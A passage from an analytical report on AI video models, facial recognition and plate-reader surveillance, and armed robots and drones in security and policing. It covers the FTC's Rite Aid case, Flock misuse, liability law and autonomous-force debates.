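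The models can also save time when investigators search old footage. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that selected frames for a person to examine from 950 videos, each labelled with an event such as burglary or fighting. The most reliable model cut review time by more than 85% and flagged something in just over 66% of the videos. A reviewer who looked only at flagged frames would have seen nothing from about a third of the videos. Some of those may never have shown the event clearly, but an investigator looking for a particular burglary would still need to know that the model might flag nothing in the relevant video.

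There is less evidence on how much results vary between repeated runs. In the 2024 study, the same model changed its answer between runs for 1% to 10% of videos. In medicine, *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73% accuracy over five identical runs on home videos of children, with seven percentage points between the best and worst runs. A security model might be more or less stable, but a buyer who tests one only once could easily get a result better than the model's average.

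Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time because the video contradicts common expectations. Asking the model three times and taking the majority answer would not correct such an error.

### What products let the models do

Many products let a model describe events or raise alerts. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists written descriptions, a daily summary and a search function for recorded video. In September 2026 the camera maker Arlo added AI detection of break-ins and fires (Morgan, 2026, *Arlo’s new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*).

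Other products respond to the person on camera. A Swann camera uses generative AI to trigger alerts and sirens and to talk with visitors, according to SafeWise's *Swann’s New AI-Enabled Camera Will Yell at Trespassers for You*. Alarm.com sells a similar service that speaks to suspected intruders.

Robotic Assistance Devices markets software called SARA. According to a product announcement carried by SecurityInformed (2024), SARA automates the control-room operator's work of reviewing flagged footage, speaking to people and contacting a manager or the police. The announcement does not show how often SARA has contacted the police without a person's approval, or how often it was right.

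A Techlicious reviewer was impressed by the progress that RAD-R, the company's home-security subsidiary, has made with AI that recognises and talks to people, but would not trust AI alone to decide whether to call the police. The reviewer preferred SimpliSafe's service, in which AI filters events and a human agent decides whether to sound an alarm or contact the authorities. Human review protects customers from a mistaken police call, but the agent cannot respond to a burglary that the AI has filtered out.

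Control rooms are also getting AI agents, which carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question. After a door alarm, an agent could find the nearest camera, check whose badge last opened the door and draft a report. In an interview with Lasky (2026), *Security Will Be Agentic*, Ambient.ai's technology chief, Vikesh Khanna, describes a move from generating alerts to reasoning about context and assessing threats. This could save an operator several minutes per alarm. But if the agent misidentifies the person at the door in its first step, it may spend the remaining steps collecting details about the wrong employee. We can't tell from a vendor interview how often that happens.

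Some police forces also use AI to answer calls. In 2025, the Halton Regional Police Service in Ontario, Canada, introduced an automated voice for its non-emergency line, which gets more than 160,000 calls a year. Human staff still handle every 911 call, according to the service's *SARA AI*. The system it describes shares its name with another company's system.

### Context, reasons and rare events

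The best argument for these models is that they can use context. Unlike a simple intrusion detector, a language model could follow an instruction to ignore uniformed staff, such as the maintenance workers who set off useless alerts in the French trial. GPT-4's answers in the 2024 study sometimes cited a uniform or a high-visibility vest. But a burglar can buy a vest, so an instruction that removes hundreds of nuisance alerts may also give intruders an easy disguise.

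Vendors can also point out that a written reason gives the reviewer something to check, which is useful when the reason names a visible fact, such as the number of car doors a man tried. But a model can write a convincing explanation for either conclusion. In one of the 2024 examples, which showed a man at a front door, GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening because he was only reading some papers. When asked about the police, it recommended calling them because he seemed to be going through someone else's mail. The annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to come to the door. A reviewer who read only the second explanation might have sent police to him.

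The models' standards also differ from one model to another. Given the same short question, the smallest models tested by Borodin and colleagues caught from 34% to 96% of abnormal clips. A vendor that replaces the model behind its product could change what counts as abnormal on a customer's site, even if the customer's instruction stays the same. Customers should repeat their tests after every such change.

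Ordinary use also reveals little about errors on rare events. 9to5Google relays a report by The Verge that Gemini called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool" and left a knife out of its summary. The same reviewer found that Gemini mistook a leaf blower for a rake. That mistake is harmless, but like the shotgun error, it confuses one long object with another. A customer could use the system for a year, see only harmless errors and conclude that it works well.

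Until someone tests current models on the decision to call the police, the evidence supports limiting them to reporting what they see to a guard. A model could report that a man tried four car doors and show the guard the video frames, and the guard could then check whether the man owns one of the cars.

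## Rite Aid and Flock, and who answers for error and misuse

Between 2012 and 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Employees could compare two photographs before acting, but still searched, accused and ejected innocent customers. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company and announced a settlement on the same day, so no court ruled on the allegations.

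### Rite Aid's watchlist

According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), the watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid connected with crime or other trouble. Their pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes photographs of identity cards. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. It did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

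When the software found a match, it sent employees' phones an alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. A "911 Alert" meant calling the police to report that a potentially violent person had come in. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

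Employees were supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave. By July 2020 most entries had no name, and staff had recorded thousands of instances of asking someone to leave because of a nameless entry. Even when the instructions in an alert were only to observe the person or offer customer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

### The false matches

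In five days, one picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the total. More than 99% of these came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, always "Bad Match".

These figures imply about 20,000 alerts during that period, or at most about one per listed picture on average. Removing a few bad pictures could therefore have prevented many false alerts, but Rite Aid left them in place.

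The system's precision is unknown because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. They recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, and the actual number was at least that high.

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Low-scoring alerts, which were more likely to be wrong, were more common in mainly Black and Asian areas and for entries with typically female names. In one case, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

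Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, and did not measure false alerts during its own pilot. It got no test results from its second vendor either. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that employees had received it. The training materials mostly covered how to use the app and add pictures, and barely mentioned false matches.

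Rite Aid replied that the facial recognition program was a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier, according to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. The 130 stores in the five-day episode were a majority of those with the system, so probably fewer than 260 stores had it. That is a limited part of a large chain, but the pilot lasted eight years, which gave the company plenty of time to measure errors.

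### What the order required

The FTC announcement and the agency's FTC guidance for businesses set out these terms:

- Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance, in stores or online, for five years.
- It must delete the pictures it collected and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same.
- Before using any other automated biometric security system, it needs solid proof of accuracy. It must then train staff, keep testing the system and shut it down if it cannot control the risk to customers.
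- It must post clear notices and tell people in writing when it adds them to such a system or acts against them because of it.
- It must investigate complaints about such actions and answer them in writing.
- It must delete biometric data within five years, subject to some exceptions.
- It may not misrepresent its privacy and security practices. It must run an information security programme with independent assessments, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

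The law firm blog Inside Privacy adds that Rite Aid must look for harms that fall disproportionately on people because of their race, sex, age or disability.

These terms would have prevented much of what went wrong, but the FTC's summaries list no payment to the people Rite Aid wrongly accused. The duty to notify people covers only future systems. A customer ejected in 2019 would have had to sue separately, possibly without knowing that facial recognition was involved.

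The FTC sued only Rite Aid and a subsidiary, not the software vendors. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the second vendor's alerts warned that a match was only probable. The FTC treated these disclaimers as reasons Rite Aid should have tested the software itself.

### Flock's shared cameras

The harm at Rite Aid came mainly from employees acting on wrong matches, while much of the harm from Flock Safety's number-plate cameras has come from police officers using accurate results for private purposes.

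The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and that the cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month. An officer can enter a plate number and see where the cameras have recorded the car, without a warrant. Officers can also search by a car's appearance or get an alert whenever it passes a camera. Police departments can share their data with each other, so an officer in one town can follow a car across state lines. Homeowners' associations and shopping centres also buy the cameras and search their own feeds.

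Following a car for weeks used to take several officers, any of whom might have asked why. Flock lets one officer do it from a desk without telling anyone.

By August 2026 the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, a former partner's new partner, or women they wanted to meet. One Kentucky officer allegedly searched for his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, according to *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* (Morales, 2026).

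The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents, including police errors. The institute is suing cities over license plate cameras, so it has an interest in finding cases, but it links to a source for each one. Some incidents involve staff accused of tracking colleagues. Prosecutors charged an Indianapolis officer with tracking fellow officers, including one she had dated. In Cheektowaga, New York, the authorities suspended two dispatchers and an officer for allegedly tracking another employee.

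### What the logs revealed, and when

Flock's system logs every search. The logs have been good evidence, but often only after someone outside the police looked at them.

| Place | Alleged searches | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600, for a police chief's ex-girlfriend and her daughter | He told her himself, and published logs later showed the number |
| Pinellas County, Florida | 300, for a woman a deputy wanted to date | Reporters noticed a pattern in the logs |
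| Mooresville, North Carolina | 31, including for an officer's boyfriend's ex-wife | The police department's own audit |

The Mooresville figures come from ABC7's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*.

In the Braselton case, the chief admitted in July 2024 that he had looked up Marci Bakely's car, but assured her it was a lapse. The searches went on for about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The log recorded them all, but he led the department that held it. When Bakely asked for a restraining order in August 2025, a judge refused because she had no evidence of current stalking. State investigators arrested the chief that November, and he died before trial.

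A log also identifies an account, which someone other than its owner may be using. Prosecutors accuse another Indianapolis officer of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

The reasons officers entered for their searches were often useless. In Norfolk, Virginia, three short entries, such as "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la". In Joplin, Missouri, a campaign group found that fewer than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case. The number of searches for the same plate would have been a better warning of misuse, since few investigations need to search for one plate hundreds of times.

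A Flock investor called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". Fifty officers would be about one in 2,800 of Flock's 140,000 active users. This is a minimum, because many departments had barely checked their logs. The institute's database lists more than 40 police employees for September 2026 alone, most of them accused rather than convicted. Closer checking probably explains much of the increase.

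### Flock's response and the cancelled contracts

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Forbes in 2025 that he did not think it was the company's job "to police the police". In April 2026 Flock introduced a tool that automatically flags suspicious searches, but left it optional. About one in four agencies had turned it on by August. According to Flock, a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct.

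On 13 August Flock announced that the tool would become mandatory by 1 January 2027, according to ABC11's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). The system will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until the department has reviewed them. Officers will have to enter a case number, except in emergencies. Flock is also cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven and letting customers choose the types of crime for which outside agencies may search their data. In September it moved away from letting officers explain a search in an open text field, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026).

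The lockout looks like the most useful change, because it doesn't depend on a supervisor becoming suspicious. But the department still does the review, which would have helped little in Braselton. An officer can also enter the number of a real but unrelated case. Storing data for less time reduces how much of someone's past an officer can reconstruct, but it doesn't prevent live tracking. The Braselton chief sometimes texted Bakely about her movements within minutes.

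Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" and wants judges to approve searches. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, replied that waiting for a warrant could delay officers when someone is in danger. An exception for emergencies would address much of that objection.

The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and contracts that cities chose not to renew, so the number of outright cancellations is lower.

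Ending a contract with Flock does not always stop its cameras. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. In St. Lucie County, Florida, officials could not determine who owned several Flock cameras or whether anyone had access to their data.

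### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police credit plate readers with finding missing people and violent suspects, and Langley cites the rescue of an abducted girl in Tennessee. CBS News' *Flock cameras lead Colorado police to wrong suspect* reports that police departments around Denver credited the cameras with helping crack a stolen-vehicle ring and a drive-by shooting. Flock says it supported more than a million criminal investigations in a year.

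Records of where cars have been almost certainly help police solve some cases. But a search can "support" an investigation without contributing much to it, and police would have solved some of these cases anyway. A better test would compare the change in the share of crimes solved in cities that use the system with the change in control cities. Results from gunshot sensors are a reason for caution, since police in Chicago and Kansas City collected more evidence with them but did not solve significantly more shootings.

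The same CBS report describes a case in which the cameras seem to have worked but the police drew the wrong conclusion. In September 2025 a sergeant from Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a $25 package. Flock's cameras had recorded her truck in the neighbouring town, where she had been driving. ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026) reports that the sergeant told her he was "100% sure" and declined to look at her own data. The police voided the summons 18 days later, after she sent them footage from her truck and location data from her phone. She is suing Flock, the sergeant, his chief and both towns.

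### One wrongful arrest, from vendor to police

In September 2023 security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped a lorry driver, Jason Killinger, as he was leaving. Facial recognition had matched him with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The guards called the police, who arrested him.

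The table sets out who is usually responsible for what in an arrest like this under American law.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | How the software performs in general | The software and its default settings | Negligence or product liability |
| Casino (deployer) | Whom it had banned, and why | The watchlist and the guards' instructions | Negligence, and responsibility for its guards |
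| Guards (reviewer and guard) | The match and the man in front of them | Whether to stop him and call the police | False imprisonment |
| Arresting officer | What the guards told him and what he checked | The arrest | Unlawful arrest |
| City | How it trained its officers | Training and policy | Unlawful arrest, if its policy or lack of training caused it |

Nobody in the chain had all the relevant information. The vendor could not know who was in the casino, and the officer probably did not know how often the software was wrong. Each could therefore assume that someone else had checked the match.

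The casino settled with Killinger on undisclosed terms, while his case against the officer continued, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. He has also sued over the police department's training, alleging that officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on facial recognition. One bad arrest alone would not make the city liable. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a detective testified that she concluded the officer had wrongly jailed Killinger and was then ordered not to write a report.

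A person's legal rights when stopped depend heavily on whether a private guard or a police officer stops them. The US Constitution's limits on searches and arrests generally bind the police but not private guards, unless the two act together. But police officers can claim immunity if earlier cases had not clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and private guards usually cannot. Many states let shops briefly detain people they reasonably suspect of theft, and a shop can generally ask a customer to leave for any non-discriminatory reason. Many of the people Rite Aid ejected may therefore have had weaker claims than someone its staff had detained.

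### Contracts and secrecy

A vendor and its customer can settle by contract who pays when something goes wrong, using a disclaimer, a cap on damages or a promise to cover the other's losses. Rite Aid's first vendor put "the entire risk" of the software's performance on its customer. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so a disclaimer does not by itself stop a wrongly accused shopper from suing the vendor. The shopper must still persuade a court that the vendor owed a duty of care to strangers whose faces its software compared.

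To prove carelessness, the shopper would need test results, thresholds and records of earlier errors. Vendors can resist publishing these by claiming they are trade secrets. Courts can order vendors to disclose them under confidentiality rules, which helps the person suing but keeps the information from other victims and buyers. A private shop usually has no duty to answer public records requests. Police do, but in practice this may not help. The sergeant refused to show Elser the video he said proved her guilt, and her lawsuit says the police never answered her later requests for it.

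Logs can help people who get access to them. Torpey's *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Tyler Murkerson, who alleges that deputies searched for his car for months while he was suing their sheriff. He wants to represent everyone whose car Georgia police looked up without recording an investigative reason. A blank reason field in the log would then be evidence for the drivers. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* counts 23 federal lawsuits against Flock, in addition to many that name only cities.

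### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which someone is wronged but nobody seems to deserve the blame. We normally blame people for harm they could foresee and control. If software learned its behaviour from data, its maker may have been unable to predict a particular mistake, and the guard who acted on it may have had no way to recognise it.

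The usual reply is that negligence law does not require anyone to foresee the particular mistake. It asks whether they could foresee that kind of harm and took reasonable care to prevent it. A well-known American formula treats a person as careless for skipping a precaution when:

**cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm**

Suppose checking a customer's identity takes an employee two minutes, which costs about 70 cents. If one alert in ten is false and a wrongful ejection does $200 worth of harm, acting on an alert without checking it causes $20 of harm on average. A shop that skips the check is careless, even if nobody there understands how the software works.

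This reply works well for Rite Aid, which could have known that blurry pictures and untrained staff would lead to false accusations without predicting which customers the software would misidentify. It also works for Flock, at least in part. Ian Adams, a criminologist, told the Associated Press that anyone with policing experience "could have reasonably foreseen" that officers would search for private reasons. Flock can answer that police departments employ the officers and hold the logs, and courts are often reluctant to blame a seller for a customer's deliberate crime. But Flock made its audit tool mandatory in 2026, which shows that it could have done so earlier.

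The main gap in the law in these cases is the lack of a remedy, since the people to blame are easy to find. The FTC's order restricts what Rite Aid may do in future, but apparently does not compensate past victims. In Idaho, the attorney general did not charge a former sheriff who had searched for his wife's car several times a day, because misuse of plate readers was not a separate crime there. At least eight states have made it one. Legislatures can fix such problems with ordinary laws, without a new theory of responsibility.

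Negligence law leaves one gap. A shop that tests its software, trains its staff and checks every match will still occasionally eject an innocent person. Suppose one alert in 1,000 still leads to a wrongful ejection, which does $200 of harm, and a further check would cost $5 per alert. The check would prevent at most 20 cents of harm per alert on average, so the shop is not careless to skip it, and the innocent customer gets nothing. Making the deployer pay for every wrongful ejection, careless or not, would close that gap, but shops would then pay for some mistakes they could not reasonably have prevented.

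## Machines that use force, from spring guns to armed robots and drones

A spring gun is a firearm that an owner rigs to go off when someone opens a door or trips a wire. It needs no computer, but the owner still delegates to it the most serious decision in security work, which is whether to shoot someone. American courts settled much of the law on such devices long before anyone sold a security robot.

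### The shotgun in the farmhouse

Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for ten years, despite boarded windows and "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height but lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about it.

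Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower right leg. He spent 40 days in hospital, pleaded guilty to theft and was fined $50. Then he sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. Owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure, unless the intruder is endangering people. The court quoted a standard statement of the law that an owner cannot do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not do in person. Edward Briney could not lawfully have sat by the bed and shot a man for stealing jars, so he could not set a spring gun to do it. A warning sign would not have made the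 force lawful.

One judge dissented because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys, who said they had only wanted to scare intruders, meant to injure anyone. If they did not, he would have held them liable only for negligence. That rule would help owners of security robots, who can nearly always say they bought the machine as a deterrent. Iowa later made it a crime to set a spring gun, or a trap meant for a person to spring, that can cause serious injury. The law, in Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), applies whether or not the owner wanted to hurt anyone.

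### Would a machine that recognises people be different?

*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) considers what the case means for modern machines. Unlike them, a spring gun shoots whoever opens the door. A machine with a camera might have spared two people killed in other cases the Iowa court listed, a policeman at the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop and a boy at the window of a chilli stand.

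But better recognition would not have helped the Brineys. Their spring gun hit the kind of person they had set it for, and they lost the lawsuit because shooting him was too much force to prevent the theft of some jars. A robot that correctly identified Katko as a burglar and then shot him would have broken the same rule.

The rule has one exception. According to a textbook the court quoted, such devices are justified against people whom the owner could lawfully injure in the same way if he were present. A machine that fired only at someone about to commit murder might qualify. But an intruder in an empty building usually has nobody to endanger, so the exception would rarely apply where owners most want an unattended guard. In an occupied building, the machine would have to tell an attacker from a resident defending herself, and judge whether anything short of shooting would stop the attacker.

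### When police and guards may use force

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set out the usual tests for police. They are not a treaty, but human rights courts often refer to them. Police may use force only if non-violent means have failed or have no prospect of working (necessity). The force must be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and to what the police are trying to achieve (proportionality). Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to respond, unless this would endanger someone or be pointless. They may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

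The Brineys' shotgun would have failed all four tests. A more capable machine could easily pass the test on warnings, which requires only a loudspeaker and a timer. The necessity test is much harder to pass, because the machine would have to determine whether something other than force could still work, such as talking for another ten minutes.

The principles also protect officers who refuse an order to use unlawful force. An officer told to shoot a fleeing shoplifter can refuse, which gives the shoplifter some protection against a bad commander. Replacing the officer with a robot that obeys every command removes that protection, unless someone else must approve the use of force.

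The principles apply to officials with police powers, especially arrest and detention, which most private guards lack. American states' laws differ, but guards can generally defend themselves and others, tell trespassers to leave, use modest force if they refuse, and in many states briefly hold suspected shoplifters. Police can also arrest people for a wide range of offences and use force to do so. Under the rule in *Katko*, a shopping centre's robot may do no more than the shopping centre's guards could. The shopping centre might therefore have to limit its robot to much less force than police could use with the same model.

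### Heyns's argument against autonomous force

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the United Nations expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. He argued against autonomous weapons in policing, meaning machines that, once activated, select and attack targets with no further human involvement. His argument has five steps:

1. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters, but police have a duty to protect the public, including suspects.
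2. Police must therefore consider each person's circumstances before using force, including what the person intends.
3. Machines have a limited understanding of human intentions and the subtleties of behaviour.
4. Using a machine to deliver force can also be an affront to human dignity.
5. Machines without meaningful human control over force should therefore have no role in policing.

The first two steps rest on established law. Spagnolo (2017) explains in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* why they make policing harder than war for a machine. In war, much depends on whether the machine can tell fighters from civilians, which it might learn to do. Police also have to judge whether force against a particular person is necessary and proportionate.

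The third step is a claim about technology and could stop being true. Research on language models and doorbell videos supports it for models from 2024, but models have changed since. The 2024 models often recommended calling the police when no crime was visible.

The fourth step would hold however accurate the machines became, but it also applies to remote control. In his 2014 report to the United Nations, Heyns gave the example of using unmanned systems against striking mine workers, which could be seen as treating them as less than human even if the weapons rarely killed. A miner hit by a rubber bullet from a drone might feel just as insulted if a person had aimed it. The dignity argument is therefore a stronger objection to unmanned force in general than to autonomy in particular.

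Heyns also had practical doubts about remote control. He said an armed drone with a distant pilot can hardly "use the minimum force required by the circumstances" (Common Dreams (2014)). Most drones cannot make an arrest or take hold of someone's arm, as an officer can, and have no option between issuing a warning and using a weapon.

He later helped write a report recommending that officials "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", according to Reaching Critical Will, which follows disarmament talks. This rule allows remote control but excludes machines that fire on their own. It also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be hard to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of machines they cannot understand. Negligence law could fill much of this version of the responsibility gap here too.

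### The reply that a machine can wait

The best reply to Heyns is that a machine has no life to defend. Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* lists this among the arguments that supporters of autonomous weapons make about war. They argue that a robot can take risks to gather more information before using deadly force. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of technology, makes the related point that police officers may panic or overreact when they believe they are in danger. An officer who sees a man reach into his jacket may shoot because waiting could get her killed. A robot can wait to see whether he takes out a gun or a phone, because waiting too long risks the loss of a machine rather than an officer.

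This is a good argument for sending a machine but not for letting it decide whether to use force, because an officer who controls a robot from another room is also safe and can also wait. Sending a robot even removes one of the most common reasons for police shootings, which is to protect the officer. Only danger to other people could then justify lethal force, and when an attacker is already shooting them, a machine can't wait any longer than an officer could.

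Removing the danger to officers could also make force more common. Ryan Calo, a law professor the institute quotes, worried less about extreme cases than about robot force becoming routine. An officer who would have to risk her life to enter a building has a strong reason to keep negotiating, and being able to send a robot instead weakens that reason.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

The debate about "killer robots" in policing often confuses remote control with autonomy, so the table separates them. Its last two rows describe plans for machines that police had not used.

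| Machine | Who or what decides on force | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The Brineys' shotgun, 1967 | The opening of the door | Autonomous |
| Automatic tear gas barrier | Someone ignoring a warning and going further in | Autonomous |
| South Korean border gun | Accounts differ | Disputed |
| Dallas police robot, 2016 | Police | Remote |
| San Francisco police policy, 2022 | One of a few senior officers | Remote |
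| Axon's stun-gun drone, 2022 | A human operator | Remote |

The simplest machines are the clearest cases of autonomy. Heyns's 2014 report attributes the tear gas system to a German company. Samsung makes the border gun, which can issue warnings and recognise raised hands as a sign of surrender. According to Spagnolo, some commentators believe the gun could in principle fire without a human decision, though Samsung disputes this.

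In July 2016, a former army reservist named Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers and wounded seven other people in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building. After hours of negotiation failed, they used a bomb-disposal robot to carry explosives to his hiding place and killed him. This was apparently the first time police had killed someone with a robot, according to *Allowing Killer Robots for Law Enforcement Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2023).

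Officers chose the target, drove the robot and set off the charge, so the legal question was the ordinary one of whether they needed to kill Johnson. He had already killed five people, and anyone who approached him was in great danger. But with the robot, nobody had to approach, so the police might also have been able to keep waiting. They also had no way to use the explosive at a less dangerous level of force. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

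San Francisco considered a written policy for such cases because California requires local politicians to approve police use of military-style equipment. In November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. The police planned to use explosive charges, not guns. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision and banned lethal use for the time being.

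*Allowing Killer Robots for Law Enforcement Would Be a Historic Mistake* treats the first vote as a sign that autonomous weapons could spread from armies to police. That may happen, but the policy covered remote-controlled robots, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it.

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, announced a plan for stun-gun drones in June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A person would have controlled each drone and decided when to fire. Weeks earlier, the company's ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members resigned. Even with human operators, the school plan involved surveillance that they objected to, and they saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve the problem of mass shootings.

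### Drones against school attackers

By 2026 another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, was installing a similar system, a drone service it sells to schools as Campus Guardian Angel. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were getting it, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* says that the company and a school allegedly also discussed stun guns and pellet guns, but that the school refused them because they might hit the wrong person.

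*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a plan to keep 39 drones in bullet-resistant boxes in the corridors of Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students and was the first to install them. When a member of staff presses an alert button, pilots in Austin launch the drones and use maps and on-board cameras to look for the attacker. They aim to confront the attacker within 15 seconds.

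If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators first try to talk the child into putting it down. If the attacker is already shooting, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel, a company official told AFP in a report carried by Dawn. This fits the UN rule on warnings, which allows police to skip a warning when the delay could lead to deaths.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that only a sworn school district officer may authorise force. This safeguard is useful but hard to combine with a 15-second target. The officer would have to see the video and decide almost at once, or give permission in advance without knowing whom the pilot will find.

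Ramming is the most dangerous option. Yona gives the drone's weight as six pounds (2.7 kg) and its top ramming speed as 60 miles an hour (27 metres a second). The energy of the impact is:

**energy = ½ × mass × speed²**

This comes to about 980 joules, more than seven times the energy of a baseball thrown at 95 miles an hour. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports a speed of 50 miles an hour, which would give about 680 joules. Either impact is easy to justify against someone who is killing children, since an officer could lawfully shoot that person. But it could badly injure a student whom a pilot has mistaken for the attacker. Bill King, a co-founder of the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "you just can't escape" the drones, and this would apply to that student too.

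A pilot can hover a drone in front of an armed person for a few seconds to check who it is, because the drone does not need to be protected. "If we get shot, we don't care, we're just a lump of plastic," the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, said, according to The Droning Company. But if the person is an attacker looking for victims, the delay may give them time to kill people.

Blad reports that the drones also cannot get through closed doors, though they can break windows that have no ballistic film. The same alert buttons can start a lockdown, in which staff close and lock classroom doors. A lockdown that works well would keep the drones out of any classroom the attacker had already entered. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, says that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it harder to find the attacker.

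Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting, and the pilot programme is unlikely to include one. *Education Week* counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May, or about 34 a year at that rate. With roughly 100,000 public schools in the United States, an average school would have one about every 3,000 years. The chance that at least one of nine average schools will have a shooting in a given year is about 0.3%. Even if these schools faced ten times the usual risk, it would be about 3%.

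False alarms will be far more common than real attacks. If each school launched the drones by mistake once every ten years, there would be about 300 mistaken launches for every real attack. Most would end harmlessly when the pilot saw an ordinary corridor. Schools will learn from these launches how well pilots recognise a false alarm, but not whether the drones can stop an attacker.

Marston compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools also install for an event that most will never experience. But engineers can test sprinklers with real fires, and a sprinkler that goes off by mistake only soaks people. The company's demonstrations are a weaker test, because an actor or a dummy does not behave like an attacker. The service costs about $8 per student a month, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*. A school of Deltona's size would pay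 about $163,000 a year, which could also fund violence prevention or more staff.

### State laws and manufacturers' pledges

American law on armed robots is patchy. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but left police free to use less lethal ones. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the agency does not regulate indoor flight, such as in school corridors. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have restricted weapons on robots more generally.

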